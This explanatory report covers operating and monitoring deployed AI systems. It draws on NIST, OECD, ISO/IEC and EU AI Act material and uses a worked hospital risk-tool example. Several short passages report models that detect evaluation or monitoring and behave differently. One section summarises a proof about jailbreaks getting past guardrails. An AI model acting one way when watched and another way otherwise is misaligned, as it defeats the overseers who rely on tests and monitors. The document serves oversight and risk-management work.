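# Operating deployed AI systems and continuously assessing their recommendations and impacts

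## What it means to operate and assess a deployed AI system

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applicants, read medical scans, rank job candidates and answer customers' questions. After people have designed, trained and tested a system and put it into use, someone has to keep it running, check whether its output is still right, and find out what it does to the people it affects. Risk-management frameworks treat this work as a separate stage in the life of a system, usually called "operate and monitor". It consists of running the system and continuously assessing its recommendations and its impacts, intended or not, in light of its objectives, the law and ethical considerations.

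Two organisations often share the work of operating and assessing an AI system. The provider develops and supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A bank that builds its own fraud detector is both. When the two are separate, neither has all the information. The provider knows how it trained the model and when it last changed it, while the deployer sees the actual cases and their outcomes.

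### Where the definition comes from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought this stage into international policy. An expert group it convened defined the stages of what it called the AI system lifecycle, and the OECD drew on that work in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation lists four phases, ending with "operation and monitoring". The phases need not occur in order, and a decision to retire the system may come at any point during operation and monitoring. In May 2024 the OECD revised the Recommendation to list seven phases, with "operate and monitor" sixth and "retire/decommission" seventh.

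Between those two versions, OECD (2022) published its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, which matches each phase to the people responsible for it, with "system operators" responsible for operating and monitoring. The framework also separates AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field", where the system's users, capabilities and breadth of use can change.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted this lifecycle in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST says it changed the lifecycle by describing the context of operation more generally and by stressing that testing, evaluation, verification and validation belong in every stage. The second change matters more here because the OECD's lifecycle places verification before deployment, whereas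 NIST also gives testers work during operation: recalibrating models with the help of subject experts, tracking reported errors, looking for unexpected properties and handling redress.

According to an appendix to NIST's framework, the people who carry out this stage operate the system and work with others to "regularly assess system output and impacts". This group is much larger than the OECD's system operators and includes domain experts, designers, auditors, compliance staff, managers, researchers and the users who interpret the output. The framework is being revised, according to a notice on the web edition of one chapter, NIST's *Audience* (2023).

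### A hospital example

A hypothetical example illustrates the definition. A hospital buys a tool that scores each patient's risk of deteriorating, meaning becoming suddenly and seriously more ill. The company that built the tool is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. Each week the tool scores 2,000 patients and flags 200 for a closer look by a nurse or doctor. In a typical week, 100 patients deteriorate, including 60 the tool had flagged.

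| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 1,760 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Two measures summarise this table. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. Here it flagged 60 of the 100 patients who deteriorated, or 60%. Precision, which medical writers often call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real. Here that was 60 of the 200 flagged patients, or 30%. Raising one measure tends to lower the other. If the hospital lowered the score at which the tool flags a patient, the tool would catch at least as many of the 100 patients who deteriorated, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

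Accuracy, the share of patients the tool classified correctly, would be a poor measure here. The tool was right about 1,820 of 2,000 patients, or 91%. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 1,900 of them, or 95%, but it would miss all 100 patients it should have flagged.

### The parts of the definition

Operating a deployed AI system includes the routine work of keeping it running. The Australian government's guidance on this stage, *Monitor*, counts maintenance as part of the stage and lists reliability and availability alongside safety and compliance. In the hospital, someone has to make sure that laboratory results still reach the tool, that the approved version is running, and that the flags appear on a screen a nurse looks at.

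"Continuously" is harder to define. NIST's appendix uses the milder "regularly". The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement that is "potentially" continuous. The looser wording is probably more realistic. A computer can count flags every hour, but nobody can know on Monday which of that day's patients will deteriorate by Thursday. How often to check depends on how soon the relevant facts exist and how much harm could build up between checks.

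A recommendation here is any output on which a person or another system may act. Examples include the hospital's risk score and flag, a ranking of job candidates, a chatbot's answer and an action that a software agent proposes. This usage is broader than the OECD's, which lists recommendations separately from predictions, content and decisions, because a prediction that nurses act on needs the same checking as an explicit instruction.

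An impact is a change that using the system causes for people, organisations or society. NIST notes that impacts can be positive, negative or both, and that the people harmed are not always users of the system. The hospital intends one impact, earlier treatment, but there may also be unplanned impacts that an operator who looks only for the intended one will not find. Nurses spend time on 140 false alarms a week, and they may check unflagged patients less often, which would be bad for the 40 patients the tool misses.

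It is debatable how far beyond the system an assessment should look. To keep their study tractable, Rao and colleagues limit it to a system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out social indicators and economic trends. The lifecycle definition has no such limit. A single hospital can reasonably measure what happens on its wards, but it can hardly measure how automated triage affects the nursing profession.

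Finally, assessing a system "in light of objectives, law and ethics" can lead to three different conclusions. Suppose the tool's overall sensitivity holds at 60% but is only 40% for patients who speak little English. The hospital may have met its stated objective and still have a legal problem, and it has an ethical problem whether or not it has broken the law. There is no formula for resolving such cases. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and it leaves the choice of measures and exact thresholds to human judgment.

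### Three questions

Most confusion about monitoring comes from treating three questions as one: whether the system has changed, whether its recommendations are right, and what effects those recommendations have. Each question requires different data, and answering one rarely answers another.

The hospital checks whether the system has changed by comparing the system's current behaviour with a baseline, a record of its earlier behaviour. Drift is a change over time in the system's inputs, in its outputs, or in how inputs relate to what truly happens. Inputs drift when a wave of influenza fills the wards with a different mix of patients. Outputs drift when the tool starts to flag 300 patients a week instead of 200. The relation between inputs and outcomes can drift when doctors adopt a better treatment for sepsis, because the same temperature and blood pressure may now carry a lower risk than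 when the provider trained the model. This third form is harder to detect because the inputs look the same as before. Changes in inputs and outputs show up in the system's own records within hours or days, but the hospital has to wait for patient outcomes before it can detect a change in how inputs relate to them.

Judging whether a recommendation was right requires knowing the true outcome, or what happened in that case, which engineers call the ground truth or the label. Sensitivity and precision cannot be calculated without it. The outcome is sometimes known only late, or never. For example, a bank that turns down an applicant will not learn whether that person would have repaid. NIST lists missing ground truth among the ways AI risks differ from those of ordinary software.

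Using a system can also change the outcomes by which people judge it. Suppose nurses respond to the flags and prevent 20 of the 60 deteriorations the tool predicted. The hospital's records now show 80 deteriorations, 40 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 50% and measured precision from 30% to 20%, even though the tool's forecasts are as good as before and the patients are better off.

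Measuring the effect of the recommendations requires comparing what happened with the tool to what would have happened without it. A count of correct flags doesn't show what would have happened without the tool. If experienced nurses had already spotted all 60 of the patients the tool correctly flagged, its sensitivity would still be 60%, but its benefit would be close to zero.

A deployed AI tool can do well on one assessment and badly on another. A tool that hasn't changed can still be wrong, either because it was wrong from the first day or because conditions have changed since. A tool's output can also change a great deal and remain correct, as when it flags more patients in a bad winter because more patients are in danger. A dashboard that shows no drift is therefore evidence only about drift.

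### Monitoring and its neighbours

Pre-release testing measures how a system performs on cases chosen in advance, while monitoring measures how it performs on the cases that arise in use. Rao and colleagues say deployment begins when a system enters "at least partial working operation", so a trial on a single ward counts as deployment if staff there act on the flags. A silent trial, in which the tool scores live patients but nobody sees the scores, falls between testing and monitoring. It provides real inputs and outcomes, so it can show whether the flags would have been right, but it has no impact on care to measure.

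An audit examines a system at a particular time against stated criteria, and is often done by someone who does not run the system. The auditor may well rely on monitoring records, but may also ask whether the hospital was measuring the right things, which is hard for people who watch the same chart every week to judge.

Incident response begins when something has gone wrong in a particular case, such as when a patient has died and the tool raised no flag. Responders have to contain the harm, find the cause and decide whether the tool stays on. Monitoring may uncover the incident, though a relative's complaint may do so sooner. In practice, monitoring and incident response overlap. The Australian guidance, *Monitor*, puts intervention and incident response under effective monitoring, and NIST groups incident tracking with the other testing tasks of the operating stage. It still helps to separate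 the activities when assigning staff, since a hospital can be good at collecting numbers but have nobody with the authority to switch the tool off.

### Why testing before release is not enough

One reason is that real use differs from testing. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in operation, and that a system's data may not represent the setting where people use it. For example, a provider may have built the hospital's tool on records from large teaching hospitals that run frequent blood tests. In a small hospital that runs fewer, the tool has less data on each patient.

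Rao and colleagues add difficulties that most affect generative systems, which produce text, images or code. The same input can lead to different outputs, so passing a test once is weak evidence that the system will pass again. Such systems also run within larger workflows that include other software and tools, which standard benchmarks do not measure. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 attended by about 200 outside experts, as well as officials from more than ten federal agencies. This is good evidence that practitioners encounter these problems, but the report does not give the rate at which well-tested systems later fail.

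Conditions also change after testing. Data that matched the setting at release become outdated, and NIST expects AI systems to need more frequent maintenance than other software because of drift. The system may change too, and the OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in 2023 partly to reflect that some systems continue to evolve after deployment. Even a fixed model can be put to a new use. For example, a hospital that tried the tool on surgical wards may extend it to maternity, where nobody tested it.

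People also adapt to the system once they have it. After a month of alarms that are false 70% of the time, a nurse may answer them more slowly. A new doctor may rely on the flag and stop looking for other signs. Testing the model on old records reveals neither change, because nobody in those records was responding to the tool. NIST observes that under some conditions people and AI together make more biased decisions than either would alone, while under others they complement each other. It also says more research is needed on how able and motivated people feel to challenge a system's output.

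Some people adapt to an AI system in order to misuse it, and there is now a mathematical argument for continuing to work on the system's defenses after deployment. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that according to the headline "supports transition" to a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof concerns jailbreaking, which is writing a prompt that gets a chatbot or similar system to produce something its operator has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. Operators defend against this with guardrails, which are rules and filters that block forbidden prompts.

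*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) models the guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Its main theorem is that any such checker can never verify some truth about the forbidden prompts, whatever proof it is given. This adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which states that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

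The proof uses statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many algorithms have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. So the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose that, for every *n*, the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. Then a short program could search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first verified case and output that prompt. The program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*. Yet it outputs a prompt that no algorithm that short can output, which is a contradiction. A second theorem covers real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, but in one branch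 of its proof the statement is false, so the checker has not failed to verify a true statement.

The result is narrower than the announcement suggests. It shows that there is a truth the checker misses, but that truth concerns how short a program could generate the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST repeats that there will always be a way through, but the proof does not establish this. The claim cannot hold without exception, because a system that refused every prompt would have no jailbreak. The theorems also do not establish that constant updating works, and Vassilev writes only that adding newly found attacks to the policy "may be effective". The announcement's practical advice is to search for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly. This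 advice rests on experience, since attackers keep finding prompts that work, and Vassilev cites recent tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The hospital's tool reads vital signs and laboratory values and takes no prompts, so the need to monitor it comes from its patients, staff and data.

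## What the voluntary standards ask for

NIST, the OECD and the international standards bodies have published voluntary documents on monitoring AI systems in use. Some organisations follow them because customers insist, others because they need somewhere to begin. Their recommendations are largely the same: an organisation should have a plan, people responsible for it, measurements, a way to hear complaints, the means to switch the system off, and records. None of the documents sets a limit on errors, such as how many patients a hospital's tool may miss.

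### NIST's outcomes and the evidence for them

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its risk management framework, lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. It sorts them into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and its risks, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers the response. Each outcome has a number, such as Measure 2.4. A companion Playbook suggests actions, and organisations can use as many or as few as they like.

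Fourteen of NIST's outcomes apply most directly to a system in use. NIST does not specify how an organisation should prove it has met them, but its suggested actions make it fairly easy to work out what a reviewer could ask the hospital for.

Two of the outcomes concern the plan. Under Govern 1.5, an organisation plans how it will monitor and periodically review its risk management, decides who is responsible and sets how often the reviews take place. In NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on this function, continuous monitoring can happen in real time or at a set frequency, so a monthly check can count. The hospital could show a dated plan with names, a budget and a calendar of reviews. Manage 4.1 is about carrying out the plan, so the plan alone is weak evidence. The hospital would need records of the plan in use, such as how staff settled the last appeal or the result of the last incident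 drill. NIST's *Manage* also suggests red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail) on a fixed schedule.

Under Measure 2.4, which is closest to what most people mean by monitoring, staff watch how the system and its components behave in use. The suggested actions in NIST's *Measure* include comparing live measurements with the same measurements from testing before release, setting alerts for unusual inputs and outputs, checking outputs against true outcomes as these arrive, and warning users when an output may be unreliable. The hospital could show its baseline, dated measurements, alert settings and a note of what someone did after each alert. If no alert has ever gone off, staff could feed deliberately distorted blood results to a copy of the tool and check whether anyone gets the alert.

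Measure 3.1 calls for people and methods to find risks that appear only after release. NIST suggests comparing the system with a simpler model or with unaided human performance, and asking support staff whether they have enough time to deal with errors. A risk register would be the natural evidence, but if every entry dates from launch day, probably nobody has been looking for new risks. Measure 3.2 deals with risks that the organisation cannot yet measure well. Its wording is weak, since the organisation need only consider ways of tracking them. The hospital could list each such risk with an owner and a substitute source of information. For example, it may have no good measure of whether new doctors rely too heavily on the flags, but a senior nurse could watch some ward rounds and write down what happens.

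Several outcomes depend on feedback from people. Measure 3.3, for example, asks organisations to give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal against results, and to use what they learn when evaluating the system. NIST suggests counting how many people know about these channels as well as how many use them. This is sensible because a hospital may receive no complaints either because its tool is good or because patients don't know how to complain. Evidence would include the notices given to patients, the number, type and results of appeals, and at least one measure that staff changed in response.

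Under Measure 4.1, an organization chooses measurements that suit the setting where the system is used, with advice from experts and users. If the nurses explain that a flag is useless after the morning round, the hospital could show a record of that conversation and a new measure of how early the flags arrive. Under Measure 4.2, the same people help interpret the results and judge whether the system is performing as intended. NIST suggests tracking how often staff override a recommendation, that is, decide not to follow it. A signed review in which doctors discuss the overrides would be better evidence than the count alone, because a low count can mean either that the tool is good or that staff have stopped questioning it.

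Under Measure 4.3, the organisation documents measurable improvements and declines, using field data and consultation. For the hospital, this means comparing performance before and after each update, having estimated in advance how much the results should vary. Under Measure 1.2, the organisation checks whether its metrics still suit the system and whether the existing safeguards work. A dated decision to keep, change or drop a metric would show that someone had reviewed it. Accuracy is an obvious metric for the hospital to review, because its tool scored worse on it than a tool that never flagged anyone.

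The remaining outcomes concern action. Manage 2.2 covers how to sustain a system's value as conditions change. To show that it has done this, the hospital must first have written down the value it expected, then kept records of maintenance and results. NIST's suggestions for this outcome include rules that limit the system's output in some settings, such as suppressing flags on wards where nobody has tested the tool.

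Manage 2.4 covers the ability to bypass or switch off a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use. NIST says this may be necessary when, for example, a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance or a fix is beyond its capacity. It suggests setting thresholds for deactivation, keeping a backup, preserving material for later investigation and setting conditions for a return to service. A convincing file would name the person who can turn the tool off overnight and include the result of a rehearsal in which the wards worked without it.

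Manage 4.2 calls for building measurable improvement into updates, with regular involvement of the people concerned. The evidence is a record of a finding, the change that followed and a new measurement. NIST notes that the right improvement may be to a working procedure, so the hospital might change who receives the flags and leave the model alone. Manage 4.3 covers telling people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and following a set process for dealing with them. NIST suggests keeping a database of errors, near-misses and incidents, with their dates, severity and responses, and another of every change to the system, with the reason for it and how staff tested it. Together with copies of the notices sent out, these databases would show most of what this outcome requires. They would also let an investigator check whether a rise in errors followed an update.

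The list is thorough but covers the three questions of change, correctness and effect unevenly. Measure 2.4 and its suggested actions address the first two quite directly. For effects, the framework relies heavily on feedback, which can miss some of them. A patient whom the tool fails to flag, for example, may never learn that a tool was involved and so be unable to appeal. None of the fourteen outcomes explicitly requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, though the suggestion under Measure 3.1 to compare it with human performance comes close. A hospital could therefore produce good evidence for every outcome and still not know whether its tool had helped anyone.

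### The framework's revision

In August 2026, notices on NIST's website still presented version 1.0 of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, from January 2023, with a revised version in progress and an update of the Playbook to follow. In the framework, NIST promised a formal review only by 2028, so the revision is early in one sense. Under the framework's numbering rules, a major revision would be 2.0 and a minor one 1.1, so the number will give some idea of how much has changed. The revised text may use "SI" for "AI", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" in non-statutory documents, although the term covers the same systems for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. An organisation that cites outcome numbers in its monitoring plan should record the version it used.

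### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. The most consequential for monitoring, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. An independent body can audit an organisation against these requirements and certify it. NIST's framework has no comparable certification.

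Clause 9 of the standard covers performance evaluation of the management system. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, and when to measure and analyse. It must keep evidence of the results, and hold internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. The controls for individual AI systems are in the standard's annex. Under control A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, the organisation documents what the system needs while it runs, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Other controls cover event logs and the communication of incidents. An organisation can leave a control out, but must justify the omission in writing.

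An auditor at the hospital could therefore ask for the monitoring plan, recent results, a sample of logs, the last internal audit and proof that managers acted on it. If everything was in order, the certificate would show that the hospital had a working system for governing its AI, but not what share of deteriorating patients the tool catches. If the tool's provider holds a certificate, it may cover how the provider develops its products, and the hospital would learn little from it about its own wards.

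ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks. It follows the structure of ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and has clauses on monitoring and review (6.6) and on recording and reporting (6.7). Evidence that an organization follows these clauses would be a risk assessment that staff have revisited, with reasons for each change. Because the standard sets no requirements, organizations cannot be certified against it.

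Two further standards describe the lifecycle, much as the OECD does. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which mainly defines terms, divides the time after deployment into more stages. Besides operation and monitoring, it includes continuous validation, in which the operator keeps checking a system that learns in use against test data, and re-evaluation, in which the organisation reviews the results so far and considers whether the objectives and requirements still make sense. ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) adapts existing systems and software standards to turn the lifecycle into processes that engineers can assign and schedule, with continuous validation as a separate process. The hospital's tool does not learn in use, so re-evaluation matters more for it than continuous validation. A short record of the decision to continue, change or retire the tool would be reasonable evidence of re-evaluation.

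ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) covers the assessment of an AI system's impacts on individuals, groups and society. It gives guidance on when to carry out and repeat an assessment, who should approve it and what to record. It also recommends setting thresholds to identify sensitive or restricted uses that deserve closer scrutiny. These differ from monitoring thresholds, which are measured values at which someone must act. If the hospital extended its tool to maternity, an updated assessment dated before the extension would show that it had followed the guidance, while one written afterwards would suggest that the assessment was a formality.

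### The OECD's due diligence guidance

Due diligence here means the process by which a company finds, prevents and deals with harm that it causes, contributes to or is linked to through its business partners. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) applies this process to AI. The guidance is voluntary and meant for multinational companies. It covers suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and finance, companies that develop or operate AI systems, and companies in any industry that use them.

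The process has six steps: put responsible conduct into company policy, identify harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate, and provide a remedy. Tracking is a separate step in the new guidance, whereas the OECD's earlier *Advancing accountability in AI* placed the continuing review of risk management under the general heading of governance. Companies should look for risks they previously missed, check whether risks they once accepted are still acceptable, and follow the system's performance in conditions like those of real use. They should also periodically check on their business partners.

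The third step also includes monitoring for drift and preparing to deactivate a failing system. The OECD recommends writing a response plan before deployment that defines what triggers action, who is on the response team and which decisions each member may take. After a suspension, there should be "a high bar" for putting a harmful model back into service. Companies that only use AI systems get less advice, but it is practical. They should test the output independently where possible and give workers affected by the system a way to raise grievances.

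Some of the OECD's examples for tracking follow NIST's outcomes almost word for word, including the one on measurable improvements and declines. Because one document drew on the other, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The OECD also maps its steps to other documents, matching tracking to the Measure function in NIST's framework, to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 on operation, evaluation and improvement, and to the EU AI Act's rules on post-market monitoring.

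The guidance adds most on remedy and business relationships, and the OECD identifies remedy and engagement with affected people as gaps in other frameworks. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should try to restore people to the position they would have been in without it, or compensate them. A company linked to a harm only through a partner should use its influence on that partner. If the hospital found that the tool often missed patients who spoke little English, it would need to report the fault, ask whether those patients deserved a follow-up appointment or an apology, and press the provider for a correction. Evidence would include the complaints procedure, the remedies people received and a contract that obliges the provider to help. Companies should also publish what they found and did, within the limits of commercial confidentiality.

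### The standards compared

| Document | Who acts | What they watch | How often | Proof they keep | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | System behaviour, risks, feedback, quality of the measures | "Regularly"; the organisation decides | Plans, results, error and change records | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | The management system, plus each AI system in operation | Planned intervals | Results, audits, management reviews, logs | Yes |
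| ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation managing AI risk | Risks and how well it treats them | The organisation decides | Risk records and reports | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Anyone who needs shared terms | Operation, continued validity, objectives | No interval | None specified | No |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Teams that build and run AI systems | Lifecycle processes, including continuous validation | The organisation decides | Outputs of each process | Not designed for it |
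| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisations assessing impacts | Effects on people and society | When the system or its use changes, and on review | Impact assessment and approval | No |
| OECD guidance | Multinational companies across the AI supply chain | Harms, remedies, business partners, system performance | "Periodic"; the company decides | Tracking results, public reports, remedies | No |

The frequency column is the least informative because every document lets the organisation set the interval. A hospital that checked its tool once a year could claim to check it regularly. Organisations can use more than one of these documents. A hospital, for example, could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise the work, NIST's Playbook for ideas about what to measure, ISO/IEC 42005 to assess impacts, and the OECD's guidance for dealing with people it has harmed. A small clinic would probably do better to take a dozen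 suggestions from the Playbook and carry them out.

### What practitioners told NIST

Two years after publishing its framework, NIST set out to learn what practitioners found difficult. Rao and colleagues published the resulting report, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. They began with 23 papers and drafted monitoring categories, partly with suggestions from three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people. Participants criticised the draft categories, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The team followed references and participants' recommendations to expand the collection to its final 87 papers.

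NIST invited people with an interest in monitoring, so their complaints may not be typical. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. The report focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider its ideas relevant to other kinds of AI.

They arrived at six categories of monitoring. The hospital examples here are illustrations.

| Category | What people check | Hospital example |
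|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The tool's sensitivity this quarter |
| Operational | Whether the service remains consistent | Hours in which the tool produced no scores |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether its output is clear and of high quality | How quickly nurses respond to flags |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to alter the data it reads |
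| Compliance | Whether it meets laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the hospital keeps the required logs |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects, including on human flourishing | Changes in nursing across many hospitals |

The categories help a hospital divide up the work, since different departments can take different rows. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, but no category fully covers whether the flags lead to earlier treatment on this hospital's wards. That question is partly about functionality and partly about human factors, and it is too local to count as a large-scale impact. If the hospital assigned one team to each row, there could be no team measuring the benefit it bought the tool for.

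Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' comments than of the papers' content, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This is plausible, though the difference could also reflect who came to the workshops. Both the comments and the papers contained relatively little about operations and compliance.

The complaint most relevant to the standards is the lack of trusted methods. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others wanted to know what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and what to do once a tool detected an anomaly. Some of the papers describe the same problem. According to one, organisations without standard metrics can end up with misleading measures of performance. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC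 42001 were both available when the participants met, but they still did not know which methods to trust.

A second group of problems comes from missing information. Providers often do not know how customers use their models, and customers cannot see the data or components behind the system they bought. Activity logs might help, but they may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share. Better software will not entirely remove this conflict between monitoring and privacy, because the detailed records that make monitoring informative also expose the people in them. Employees also sometimes use AI tools through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with nothing to monitor.

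Participants said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and that companies have little reason to report their own incidents. Qualified staff are scarce. One participant said that an organisation that wants to study its system in use can wait months for internal approval. Vendors release new features faster than customers can check them, and human reviewers cannot keep up as a system serves more people.

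Rao and colleagues also list problems within each category:

- For functionality, teams lack baselines, thresholds and reliable true outcomes, and have difficulty detecting drift and following performance over long periods.
- In operations, logs lie scattered across many machines, and the costs of human labour are easy to overlook.
- On human factors, little research covers how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour over time. Surveys that pop up on a screen tend to attract only unhappy users.
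- Security teams may face a model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring.
- For compliance, many organisations do not look for breaches of their own terms of service, and laws differ between places.
- On large-scale impacts, there are few measures of benefit, and incident databases can miss a harm spread thinly over thousands of people. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot follow or recall them after release.

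The open questions are still basic. Participants asked who should monitor, who should fix the problems monitoring finds, and how to avoid pushing the work onto users. They also asked whether the effort should depend on a system's risk, and when an AI feature inside an ordinary product becomes too minor to monitor. One asked about frequency: "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They disagreed, or had no settled view, about which pre-release tests remain useful after release, how monitoring differs from auditing, and how much of the work to automate. Rao and colleagues record these questions without answering them. Someone writing a monitoring plan can best use the report as a list of things that could go wrong with the plan.

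### Outcomes without thresholds

The practitioners' complaint is in effect an objection to the standards themselves, which name results but leave out the methods and thresholds that would make those results meaningful. Two hospitals could use the same tool, with one investigating if sensitivity drops below 55% and the other waiting until it drops below 20%. Both could claim to meet the relevant NIST outcomes, because each has a documented threshold, a responsible person and a schedule of reviews. A patient would have good reason to care which threshold her hospital used, but she couldn't learn it from that claim. NIST even allows an organisation to leave a risk unmeasured as long as it documents that it has done so.

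The usual reply is that monitoring depends on the use. Several of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed support this, arguing that oversight has to fit its context and that the same measure works better in some sectors than in others. The hospital's precision of 30% may be quite acceptable when a false alarm takes five minutes of a nurse's time, but it would be intolerable in a system that stopped people's welfare payments. A single number for all AI systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. It would also tempt organisations to improve the number at the expense of what it is meant to measure, a danger that workshop participants raised too. A detailed standard would also go out of date quickly because the systems change so fast.

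The reply is convincing about thresholds but much less convincing about methods. Suppose the first hospital applies its 55% threshold every week and has 100 deteriorating patients each time. Even if the tool's real sensitivity stays at 60%, its measured sensitivity will fall below the threshold by chance in about one week in eight, assuming that the patients are independent of one another. Pooling four weeks of results reduces this to about one time in fifty, but the hospital may then take longer to notice a real decline. The calculation is the same for a bank or a recruitment agency. A general standard could therefore require every organisation to state how often its threshold will raise a false alarm and how large a decline it can detect, while letting the people who know the work set the threshold.

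NIST mentions control limits and confidence intervals, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires methods that give valid results. Neither explains how to choose among methods for a given problem, which is what the practitioners wanted to know. Standards for particular uses, such as predicting deterioration in hospitals, could also propose thresholds, because the consequences of missing a patient or raising a false alarm are similar enough from one ward to the next. Until such standards exist, a claim to follow NIST's framework, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, is a reason to ask an organisation for its thresholds, its recent results and what it did the last time a result crossed a threshold.

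## What the law requires after deployment

Laws on deployed AI systems specify who must watch a system, what records to keep and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Legislators have mostly chosen not to set the thresholds that the voluntary standards leave open. The European Union's AI Act (2024) is the most detailed of these laws, although its main duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, federal agencies, banks and makers of medical devices all follow different rules, and banks have followed theirs for fifteen years.

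### The provider's duties in the EU

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system may be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. It may also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under an EU law listed in Annex I. The hospital's tool would probably qualify this way, since Annex I includes the law on medical devices.

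The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. Many web pages still give the old text, so anyone looking up these duties should check the page's date.

Post-market monitoring is the Act's term for how a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of its system to find out when something needs correcting. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* gives the full definition. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk AI system must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the AI system's life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. It uses the data to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Where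 relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI system interacts with others. At the hospital, that might include a second tool that uses the risk scores to plan nurses' rounds.

The provider sets all this out in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that regulators can inspect. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template, and a list of elements every plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* has this older wording. The current version, on the European Commission's *Article 72* (2026), instead requires the Commission to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Legislators describe the template as voluntary.

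They made this change to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation, which was also why the European Commission proposed it in November 2025. But plans will be harder to compare. A regulator looking at ten tools that predict deterioration may find ten different ways of measuring it. Makers of medical devices already have monitoring plans under medical device law, and they may add the new elements to those plans if doing so protects people equally well.

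A more serious weakness is that Article 72 gives the provider no right to demand data from its customers, and refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. Practitioners told NIST that providers often do not know how customers use their models, and the Act leaves that problem largely to their contracts. Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces. The exemption is understandable, but it means that a provider may know least about uses in which an error can deprive someone of their liberty.

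### The deployer's duties in the EU

The 2026 amendment did not change the deployer's duties in Article 26. As the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, and make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system's operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

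The duty to monitor is limited because deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the supplier's instructions require a monthly comparison of flags with outcomes, the hospital has to make that comparison. If they require only a check that scores appear on the screen, an inspector probably could not demand much more under this article. The supplier therefore has a lot of influence over how closely its customers monitor the system, and it has a commercial interest in good results.

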